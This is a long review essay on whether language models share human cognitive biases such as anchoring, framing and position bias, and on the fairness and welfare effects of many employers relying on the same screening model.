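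Suppose two clocks are both ten minutes fast at noon. The first runs at the right speed but was set wrongly. The second was right at noon yesterday and gains ten minutes a day. The matching error doesn't show that the causes differ, or that at noon tomorrow the first clock will be ten minutes fast and the second twenty. Resetting them would permanently fix only the first. Even knowing that the clocks are wrong requires an independent standard of time, because two correct clocks would also agree.

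People draw at least five conclusions from a model's human-like answers, and each conclusion needs its own evidence. The conclusions are that a similar process produced the answers, that the bias came from human text, that the model made the same kind of error, that it will share people's other biases, and that the same remedies will work.

### A similar process

When a model shows the same bias as people, the strength of the evidence that it works as they do depends on how many other processes would produce that bias. Suppose an irrelevant number pulls estimates towards it in every system that works as people do, and in half of the systems that work differently. Finding that pull in a model then doubles the odds that it works as people do. If the odds were 1 to 9, they become 2 to 9, so the probability rises only from 10 to 18 per cent. A match in finer details would be stronger evidence,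 because fewer other processes would produce it.

A bias in the same direction as the human one can reveal little about how a model reached its answer. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had six models answer as "digital twins" of particular people, using each person's earlier survey answers. One problem asked for the probability that a person described in a personality sketch was an engineer rather than a lawyer. All six models gave a lower probability when the group had 30 engineers than when it had 70, but three of them often repeated the proportion stated in the problem. Someone who weighed the sketch against the group's make-up would also give a lower probability for the group with 30 engineers, but by quite different reasoning.

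A better test is to change something that should affect the process. Many psychologists attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If the reasoning that a model writes out works like human deliberation, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan's reasoning models showed no such reduction across the six biases, though they used only limited amounts of reasoning. Their shifts, regardless of direction, were on average 0.031 larger than those of their non-reasoning counterparts (95 per cent interval −0.010 to 0.074), on a scale that runs to 1. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size, but found no comparable gain on other biases.

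The opposite mistake is to dismiss what a model does because it does it differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this mechanistic chauvinism. They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. The model can still add, and the test is whether its method works on new sums. Similarly, if a model tends to choose the first option because of how attention works, that bias is as real as a voter's tendency to choose the first name on a ballot.

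Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a model which fails a test lacks the ability being tested. In one example they cite, researchers checked whether models knew that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. When asked which sentence was better, models often did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The results of bias tests can also depend on how the model is tested. In Kang's audit of question order, swapping the letters that stood for the answers sometimes changed whether the model passed.

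### An origin in human text

Models' biases may come from the human writing they learn from. Itzhak and colleagues tested at which stage of training the biases arise. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the training data and methods. OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each model on each collection three times, using different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. They then scored the twelve resulting models on 32 biases.

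If the biases came from the instruction data, models trained on the same data should have had similar scores. When each model's 32 scores were treated as a point in space, models with the same instruction data were about 4 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, which could be chance. Models built on the same pretrained model were about 11 per cent closer, which was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained on shared instruction data.

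The next table shows the scores for two of the biases before and after each model's usual instruction tuning. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome compared with a probable one. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
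| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

After the instruction data were exchanged, most OLMo versions still had negative scores on these biases, and most T5 versions still had positive ones. The pretrained model therefore seems to determine the direction of a bias. But the scores were close to zero before instruction tuning, so tuning brought the biases out. Itzhak and colleagues describe the biases as latent in the pretrained model, but this is an assumption about how the model works internally, which the experiment didn't test.

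The experiment also can't separate the effect of the training text from that of the architecture. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, and T5 processes its prompt without a causal mask. Any of these differences could have produced the different biases. Llama2 and Mistral are more alike in design, but they too differ in more than their training text. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture from scratch on several bodies of text, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. The distinction matters most for order effects, since Chowdhury found that the first tokens had extra influence even in an untrained network with random weights. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists architecture and training on biased people's ratings as sources of bias separate from human text.

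Text can also transmit a bias by describing it. A model might learn loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, from people who show it or from psychologists who describe it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o and Qwen showed loss aversion even when the prompt explicitly described it as a bias. When the prompt contained a detailed scientific report, the size of the bias described there predicted the size of the bias in the model's answers. Because the reports were in the prompt, this is only indirect evidence about what models learn in training, but it suggests that models could acquire human biases partly from research on those biases.

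### Which answers are errors?

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad uses what he calls a surrogate account, which counts a model as biased if a person who answered the same way would be biased. He adds that there would be little reason to test models for human biases if they were subject to completely different norms. The account also helps to defend models, because any argument that clears people of a bias should clear a model that gives the same answers. Thorstad applies the account to three published allegations of bias.

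In a puzzle called the selection task, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people are asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace without a two would break the rule, so the logical choice is to turn over the ace and the seven. Far fewer than 10 per cent of people do so, and most turn over the ace and the two.

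In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this is reasonable if people take the rule as a claim about probabilities and turn the cards they expect to learn most from. Suppose one card in ten has an ace and one in five has a two. Someone thinks it equally likely that an ace always comes with a two and that aces and twos are unrelated, so their uncertainty is one bit. The table shows how much of that uncertainty turning each card removes on average.

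| Card turned | Ace | Two | Seven | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information, in bits | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Turning over the two is more informative here than turning over the seven because aces are rare. A seven will almost certainly have no ace behind it, whether or not the rule holds.

Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave the task to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. It made the logical choice at most about half of the time, and in many versions at most a fifth, and it strongly tended to turn the card corresponding to the two. Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts the probabilistic defence for people should accept it for the model. But a model could also pick the ace and the two without weighing any probabilities, either because the rule mentions them or because texts about this famous puzzle report that people pick them.

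Thorstad's defence of the models against the charge of availability bias is stronger. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, using a dataset in which 85 per cent of the examples were labelled "no interaction". They then replaced every medical term with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20 per cent of the time. After training on the full dataset, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" for 72 per cent of these blank descriptions. Thorstad replies that a model should favour the category that was most common in its training data when the description gives it no other information. The 20 per cent standard is also arbitrary, because merging the other four categories into one would raise it to 50 per cent. He suggests that GPT-3 relied too little on the 85 per cent base rate, if anything. But after only 100 training examples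 it chose "no interaction" about 98 per cent of the time, which is well above that rate.

The anchoring allegation comes from Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt's *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). They gave two early code-writing models programming problems, each preceded by a tempting but wrong solution. The models solved fewer problems and often copied lines from the wrong solution. Thorstad answers that the added code was relevant, since in many cases it contained the first lines of a correct solution, and that a model trained mostly on helpful prompts can reasonably assume that nobody is trying to mislead it. This explains why the models used the code, but it is a weaker defense of their final answers, because each prompt also described in English what the program should do and gave examples of correct results, which a careful programmer would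 have checked.

### A bias that Thorstad grants

In the standard experiment on framing, people choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Some read how many people each programme would save, and others how many would die. Both versions describe the same programmes, but Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that 28 per cent of people chose the riskier programme in the first version and 78 per cent in the second. Talboy and Fuller reported the same pattern in language models in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023). In a 2024 summary of an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad accepted this as good evidence of a framing effect and called the effect undesirable. The revised paper only lists framing among the biases that still need assessment.

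Framing effects show that a model can make the same kind of error as people without answering as they do. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, GPT-3 erred in the same direction as people. It chose the risky programme 11 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned lives saved and 60 per cent when it mentioned deaths, provided the chance of saving everyone was below one half, as in the original experiment. The seven newer models that Kraishan tested shifted the opposite way. On the surrogate account this is still a bias, because a person whose choices depended on the wording would break the same norm whichever way they shifted.

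Resemblance to human bias can count in a model's favour. Thorstad takes up Dasgupta and colleagues' point that when two very different systems give the same odd answer, the answer may be reasonable, since it would be surprising for both to make the same mistake. This argument depends on the two systems reaching the answer independently, but models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may be copying it. The argument gets weaker as the evidence that a bias came from human text gets stronger.

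### Can position bias be defended?

The most promising defence of position bias is that order often carries information. People tend to put their best suggestion first, and a model that has learned this could favour the first option as reasonably as it treats the code in a prompt as relevant. In the formula for paired comparisons, the order term b works exactly like a prior belief about which slot holds the better option. A judge with b = 0.8 acts as if the first option had a 69 per cent chance of being better before it reads either one.

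For some judges, the implied belief is absurd. Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate of about −4.7 corresponds to odds of 110 to 1 that the second summary is better, and it is hard to imagine a body of text from which a model would learn this. Such a belief also should not reverse when the article moves from before the summaries to after them, as DeepSeek-V3.1's preference did. If the preference came only from a sensible assumption about order, it should disappear when the judge is told that the order means nothing. When Xu and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the scores in a rubric, it made practically no difference.

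Agreement between different systems can't be used to defend position bias either, because different model judges favour different positions. Always taking the first option is harmless when both are equally good, as with a shopper choosing between two identical kettles, but it is an error for a judge's verdict to follow the order when one option is better. Position bias is therefore a clearer case of error than anchoring or availability.

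### Do biases come as a set?

Studies that cover many biases at once find that language models reproduce human biases unevenly, so a tester who finds anchoring in a model can't assume it has the others. This differs from people, who usually show many of the classic biases if they show one, at least as a group. It also conflicts with *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which maintains that models reproduce the human range of biases, often in exaggerated form.

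Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The average share of biased answers across the eight biases ranged from 17.8 per cent for o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. The differences between biases within a single model were even larger. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer less than 1 per cent of the time in tests of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but 47 per cent of the time in tests of representativeness.

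These rates don't show whether models are more or less biased than people, because the study compared models only with each other. The kind of objection Gigerenzer raised also applies to some of the answers counted as biased. One example offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the researchers count taking the sure 100 as biased, although ordinary theories of rational choice allow people to dislike risk.

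*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. It put 16 classic questions to twelve models from 2022 to 2024, 100 times each, and sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other. In one preference question, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both cases the safe option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the safe option both times in every run.

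| | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models were less rational than smaller and older ones on the preference questions, but more rational on the belief questions. So models do not become uniformly more or less human-like as they improve. The belief questions have correct answers that are easy to find in textbooks, which may have helped. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual errors on classic tests, and suggests that they may simply recognise the problems.

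Kraishan tested newer models on less familiar questions, the management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues. The next table shows scores averaged over seven models, and a positive score means a shift in the same direction as the human bias.

| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 |
| Availability | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing project because of what one has already spent) | −0.070 |
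| Confirmation bias | −0.139 |
| Framing | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 |

In all seven models, every bias except anchoring and availability ran opposite to the human direction. With only five questions per bias, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable. The loss aversion effect was large but varied greatly from question to question. Kraishan suggests this is the result we would expect if the models simply chose the option with the highest average payoff.

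Zhang and Ma counted how many of 16 effects found in a human sample each model reproduced. The count ranged from five for Gemma-4-31B to eleven for DeepSeek V4-Flash, although the models had instructions to answer as particular people. Predicting the human effect every time would therefore have been right for between 31 and 69 per cent of the effects, depending on the model. The sunk-cost effect, which is closely related to escalation of commitment, was reversed in five of the six models. When one outcome was more frequent than another, every model always bet on it, which is the best strategy, but only 30 per cent of people did. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where it carries some risk, but the five models with published figures refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time.

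Researchers disagree about why models depart from people. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human. Kraishan proposes that the same kind of training may have pushed newer models past neutral to the opposite bias. Both could be right about the generation of models they studied, but neither study tested its conjecture.

### Do the same remedies work?

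Remedies one might try for bias in people, such as more thought, better information or a warning, mostly work poorly in models, and some backfire. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, which raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 per cent on preference questions and 3.3 per cent on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice didn't help further. In another version, they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's research on how people misjudge risky choices and told the models to avoid these mistakes. Rational answers then fell by about 29 per cent, and human-like answers rose by about 20 per cent.

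The researchers blame information overload. *Mimicry Without Understanding* suggests another explanation, that a model tends to choose the way people do after reading a summary of how they choose. One could test this by replacing the summary with an equally long text about something else. If the models then stayed rational, length would not be the cause.

A forecasting experiment compares more directly how information affects models and people. The forecaster sees a chart of 40 values from a random series in which some share of each value carries over to the next. People tend to overestimate that share, and an earlier study found that explaining how the series works made no difference to their forecasts. Bini and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made roughly correct short-term forecasts without the explanation, but made more human-like errors when given it.

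More detail in the prompt helps with some biases. Knipper and colleagues found that it reduced biased answers by up to 14.9 per cent for availability bias, but made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that had other causes. Some of the best remedies for models are useless for people. A tester can show a model acting as a judge the options in both orders in separate runs, but a person would remember the first time.

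### A source of tests

The analogy has been most useful for suggesting what to test. Jones and Steinhardt started from human anchoring and found that a wrong solution in the prompt makes a model's code worse, a useful finding whether or not "anchoring" is the right word for it. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities in this way, as a guide to what to look for rather than a condition that a model has to meet. Kraishan likewise values the comparison with human deliberation as a "hypothesis generator", although the main prediction drawn from it failed.

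Tests on models can also suggest experiments on people. When the chance of saving everyone was above one half, GPT-3 chose the risky programme 84 per cent of the time in one version of the disease problem and 94 per cent in the other. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* proposes that people might do the same, which a new study could check.

The list of human biases is an incomplete guide to testing models, though. Someone who tests only for the human response to framing would not find it in Kraishan's seven models, and would miss a shift of about a third of the scale in the opposite direction. Tests therefore need to count shifts in both directions. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) argues more generally that relying on tests designed for people can hold research back. Some of the most revealing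 tests of models have no human counterpart. For example, changing the name in the opening instructions made GPT-4o favour a rival chatbot over ChatGPT.

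## Why does a bias matter more when one model makes many decisions?

A biased manager affects only the people who apply to that manager, but thousands of employers may use the same biased model. Even a slight bias can then skew a large number of decisions. These decisions are also correlated, so every employer using the model may reject the same person for the same reason. Biased decisions can also feed back into later ones by shaping the data and human judgements behind them. The correlation has caused the most dispute, because some researchers doubt that it does the harm its critics describe.

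### A slight bias, repeated

Suppose a model compares a million pairs of equally good job applicants and picks the first 60 per cent of the time. The first applicant then wins 600,000 times, 100,000 more than without the bias. The effect on each applicant depends on how the employer orders them. If software shuffles them every time, each applicant comes first half the time and wins 50 per cent of comparisons, the average of 60 and 40, so the bias is only noise for each of them. If the list is alphabetical, an applicant called Young nearly always comes second and wins only about 40 per cent. The disadvantage grows when an applicant has to win several comparisons in a row. Someone who is always second wins three in a row 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for someone who is always first.

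Shuffling the applicants makes the process fairer but not more accurate, because their order can still determine the result when one applicant is better. Asking the model to compare them in both orders addresses more of the problem.

Human biases add up when people share them. Ohio's voters favoured the first name on the ballot, but varying the order between precincts limited the damage. Managers' biases may differ, with some favouring the first applicant they see and others the last, so they partly cancel out. Copies of one model with the same prompt all favour the same position, so their biases add up.

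### Ten applications

Someone applies to ten employers, each of which accepts 30 per cent of applicants. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. If they all rely on the same decision from one model, the chance is 70 per cent.

| Who judges | Chance of no offer | Average number of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judges | 2.8% | 3 |
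| One model for six employers, independent judges for the other four | 16.8% | 3 |
| One model for all ten | 70% | 3 |

The average number of offers is the same because the shared model gives 30 per cent of applicants ten offers each and everyone else none. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related models, and polyculture when they judge separately. Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them.

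Employers that use the same model don't always get the same decision. Suppose ten employers use a model that gives "accept" a probability of 0.3 for an applicant. If each employer's software samples a decision using the model's probabilities, the ten decisions are independent and the chance that all ten are rejections is 2.8 per cent. If the software always takes the most probable decision, all ten employers reject the applicant.

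The effect of a bias also depends on whether the cue that sways the model stays the same for an applicant from one employer to the next. Suppose everyone applies to ten employers, and at each one an irrelevant cue gives half of the applicants a 50 per cent chance of acceptance and the other half 10 per cent. If the cue is a place in a list that each employer shuffles afresh, every applicant has a 30 per cent chance at each employer, and 2.8 per cent of applicants get no offer. If the cue is prose style and applicants send the same letter to every employer, the same people are favoured each time. Only 0.1 per cent of those with the favoured style get no offer, compared with 35 per cent of those with the other style. The bias at each employer is the same size in both cases.

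Using different models wouldn't help if they shared the same bias, and many models do seem to favour model-written text. But if five employers used models that favoured one style and five used models that favoured the other, every applicant would have a 50 per cent chance of an offer from each of five employers and a 10 per cent chance from each of the other five. Only 1.8 per cent would get no offer.

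*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by the random elements of a training run from errors caused by the data. Training several models on the same data with fresh randomness can make it much less likely that they all misjudge the same person, but only when the errors come from that randomness. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a particular group. A random dataset of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to below 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records.

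### Is an arbitrary rejection a wrong?

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, even if it seems unfair to reject a qualified person because of prose style or a place in a list. Their example is a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. This is a poor way to find good staff, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests well. The manager would wrong an applicant by discriminating by race or by breaking a promise to use certain criteria, but those wrongs have little to do with arbitrariness.

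Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when one system replaces a thousand managers. An applicant can look for a manager who doesn't care about shoelaces, but can't avoid a quirk that every employer's software shares. Exclusion from most jobs or loans harms a person enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary criterion provides none. Even a criterion that serves the employer may not be enough. The argument applies to individuals as well as groups, because a model can pass the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same qualified person everywhere.

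For this reason, Creel and Hellman would rather break up the pattern of rejections than hunt for every arbitrary criterion. They recommend keeping several models of about equal accuracy and picking one at random for each decision. If ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, one model might find all of the ten except Juan, and another all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Random selection gives both of them a chance, and employers lose little or nothing. But this works only if the models make different mistakes, so it can't help with a bias that all the available models share.

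### The number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared model doesn't leave more people without jobs. The ten-application example keeps each employer's acceptance rate at 30 per cent, so 97 per cent of applicants get at least one offer from independent judges, but only 30 per cent get one from the shared model. Since a person can take only one job, the comparison assumes more than three times as many jobs when the judges are independent.

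Suppose instead that there are jobs for 30 per cent of applicants in both cases. Ten independent employers then have to be much more selective. Each can accept only a share p of applicants such that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.3

which gives p ≈ 0.035. With each employer accepting 3.5 per cent, 70 per cent of applicants still get nothing, exactly as under the shared model.

This reply is convincing for jobs and college places, and roughly for loans, since lenders have limited funds. The figures of 2.8 and 70 per cent are correct for one applicant at fixed acceptance rates, but they can't predict unemployment. Monoculture can still exclude more people where one person's success doesn't use up a place. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

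In later work, Creel puts more weight on whether a human ever considers an application. More applicants could reach a human reviewer under polyculture, where employers use different models, even if the number of jobs stayed the same. Hedden and Raghavan answer that being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can be useful practice.

Monoculture can also change who is left out. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, but not always the same group, a single shared algorithm is certain to shut out one group, while a mixture of algorithms may leave room for somebody from each. With milder biases, a mixture can be worse. A group that no algorithm ranks at the bottom is safe under monoculture, but under a mixture its members can all come second everywhere and get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture would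 leave the same people unemployed year after year, because any decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent performance. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

Their point about the number of people excluded holds whatever biases the models have. Their answer about who is excluded is less reassuring when the bias is triggered by a cue such as prose style. An applicant's qualifications may improve while their style stays the same, so a model can respond to the improvement and still penalize the style every year. However, this objection applies equally to a polyculture of different models that all penalize the same style.

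### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers themselves can lose by sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm uses either its own ranking or a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

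Suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's statistical models, the probability of a ranking is multiplied by a constant factor for every pair in the wrong order. If that factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the shared one, the best candidate comes top 57 per cent of the time in a firm's own ranking and 60 per cent of the time in the shared one. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

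| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| The shared ranking | 0.638 | 0.618 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 0.618, less than the 0.621 each would get if both used their own rankings. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm judges the candidates independently and may find someone the first overlooked. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time when the firms share a ranking and 11.6 per cent when they don't.

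The loss in this example is only about half a per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent in one of their examples, and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 in another with three firms. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one simulation with 15 candidates it was better than independent judgement of the same accuracy. Employers gain from sharing an algorithm if it is accurate enough.

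### Many employers

Independent judgement can have a much larger advantage when there are many employers. In the model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), each applicant has a true value, which employers estimate with random errors. Employers all use the same estimate under monoculture, while each makes its own under polyculture. They make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, which settles at the level that just fills the jobs. Under polyculture, an applicant therefore gets a job if the highest of their estimates is above the cutoff.

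Ranking applicants by that highest estimate can be surprisingly accurate. Suppose one applicant is worth 0.7 and another 0.6, and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With one estimate each, the weaker applicant gets the higher estimate about 40 per cent of the time. With 25 estimates each, both applicants' highest errors are usually close to 0.5, so the weaker applicant has the highest estimate only about 3 per cent of the time. As the number of employers grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even though the employers share no information.

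This result holds only if very large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution. Peng and Garg's later paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), showed that the result reverses when extreme errors are more common. With many employers, the highest estimate of an applicant then mostly reflects one lucky error, and as the number of employers grows, hiring approaches random selection.

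Monoculture has advantages for applicants in this model. An offer from one employer means an offer from all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Sending more applications doesn't improve anyone's chances, which removes an advantage of people who can afford to apply widely. But Peng and Garg point out that their results do not address the spread of biases through monoculture. If all 25 employers subtract 0.3 from their estimate of anyone with a certain prose style, that person's highest estimate also falls by 0.3, and the drop would be the same with any number of employers.

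Human judges also make correlated errors. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A fair comparison is therefore between people who share some biases with each other and models that may share more. If managers' judgements are already highly correlated, employers lose little independence by adopting a common model.

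Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared algorithm can be built from many separate ones. They simulated 1,000 candidates and compared three systems, in which employers used one shared estimate, their own separate estimates, or a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average led to the best hires, separate estimates came a close second, and the single shared estimate was further behind. But collecting every employer's judgement may be impractical.

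### A limit on the loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds how much employers can lose when they are free to choose among any number of shared and private rankings. Once no employer can gain by changing its own choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best set of choices would produce.

The proof compares the actual hires with the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best set of choices. If firms that hire earlier have already taken at least half of the value of those best-case candidates, the actual total includes that half. If not, more than half is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could get at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they use in the best case. Since no firm gains by switching, their actual total must also be more than half of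 the best-case total.

The researchers describe this as reassuring, although a guarantee of half still allows a large loss. It also requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put a better candidate above a worse one as the reverse. A biased judge can violate this condition. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best total can exceed the actual total by a factor of up to

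1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

With no bias, δ is 0 and the factor is 2. If a bias can put the worse candidate ahead 60 per cent of the time, then 1 − δ is 40/60 and the factor is 3.25. If the order of candidates were fixed, Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias of about 110 to 1 would give a factor of more than 12,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Shuffling the candidates helps because a better option then wins more often than a worse one on average.

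The limit also concerns only the total value to employers. If two candidates are equally good, employers lose nothing when a model always rejects the one with the less familiar prose style, but that candidate misses out on the job every time.

### Agreement compared with what?

To judge whether models agree too much, researchers need to know how much they would agree if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this baseline depends on choices the researcher makes. A common baseline uses only the models' accuracy. If two independent models each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they should both be right on 49 per cent and both wrong on 9 per cent, so they should agree on 58 per cent.

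Now suppose half of the questions are easy and each model gets 95 per cent of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45 per cent right. Each model's overall accuracy is still 70 per cent. Even if their errors are independent on every question, the models agree on 90.5 per cent of the easy questions and 50.5 per cent of the hard ones, or 70.5 per cent overall. Anyone using the simpler baseline of 58 per cent would mistake the extra 12.5 points for monoculture.

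When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for two large collections of test results, most of the excess agreement that earlier methods had found shrank, and some became slightly negative. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models in a sample make the same mistake because they are alike, the question appears to be hard. OpenAI's models looked almost independent when the researchers analysed them alone, but correlated when the sample included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

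The choice of baseline matters most for explaining why models agree. An applicant whom every model misjudges gets no offers, whether the models share a quirk or the application is hard to assess. Researchers can measure that harm by counting how often every model rejects the same qualified person, without choosing a baseline for independence. The baseline matters again for choosing a remedy, since replacing one model with several won't help much with applications that are hard for all of them to assess.

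### Learning from biased decisions

An employer learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so mistaken rejections tend to go uncorrected. Suppose 80 per cent of graduates from a little-known college do well, but employers stop hiring from it if the first graduate they try does badly. If all employers rely on the same records, there is a 20 per cent chance that they all stop hiring from the college after one bad result. If five employers learn separately, the chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

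Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They proved a more general version for repeated choices between two options. In the long run, separate groups of learners are more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option than one group with shared information. Separate learners also did better in simulated hiring, though pooling all their initial information gave the best hires. In practice the problem may be milder, because large platforms deliberately try some uncertain options and employers can't all hire the same top candidate.

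Model judges can also pass on their biases when developers use them to select training data. Suppose a judge compares random pairs of texts written in two equally good styles, and picks the same style in 60 per cent of the pairs that contain both. The developers train the next model on the winning texts, and it uses each style as often as those texts do. If the favoured style starts at 50 per cent of the texts, its share rises to about 55 per cent after one round, 60 after two and 65 after three. A position bias would not build up this way if the order of each pair were random, because neither style would gain from it on average.

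People can pick up a model's bias too. In experiments that Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in 2024, people judged whether groups of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and chose "sadder" about 53 per cent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time. Other people who then worked with this system became more inclined to choose "sadder", and the effect was stronger than when people interacted with each other. The system was a small image classifier, and the task was far simpler than hiring. But if the same happens with language models, managers who check a model's recommendations for bias may gradually adopt that bias.

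## What has been measured in hiring, shopping and other automated selection?

The largest study of real automated hiring decisions examined a system that is not a language model. Evidence about language models comes mostly from experiments and simulations, with no real jobs at stake. Researchers can use real decisions to study what happens to applicants when many employers share a vendor, and experiments to test which irrelevant features sway a model's choice, but so far nobody has done both at once.

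### Four million applications to one vendor

The company pymetrics sold screening software to employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random people in its database. It recommended applicants whom the model scored above 0.5. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reading their applications, since the average job attracted about 2,400 applicants.

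*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of almost 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Each of the 3.4 million applicants had a permanent ID, so the researchers could follow a person from one employer to the next. The records show how a shared algorithm affects applicants, but they contain no evidence about cognitive biases, because the games applicants played contain no order of options, irrelevant number or prose style that could bias a model.

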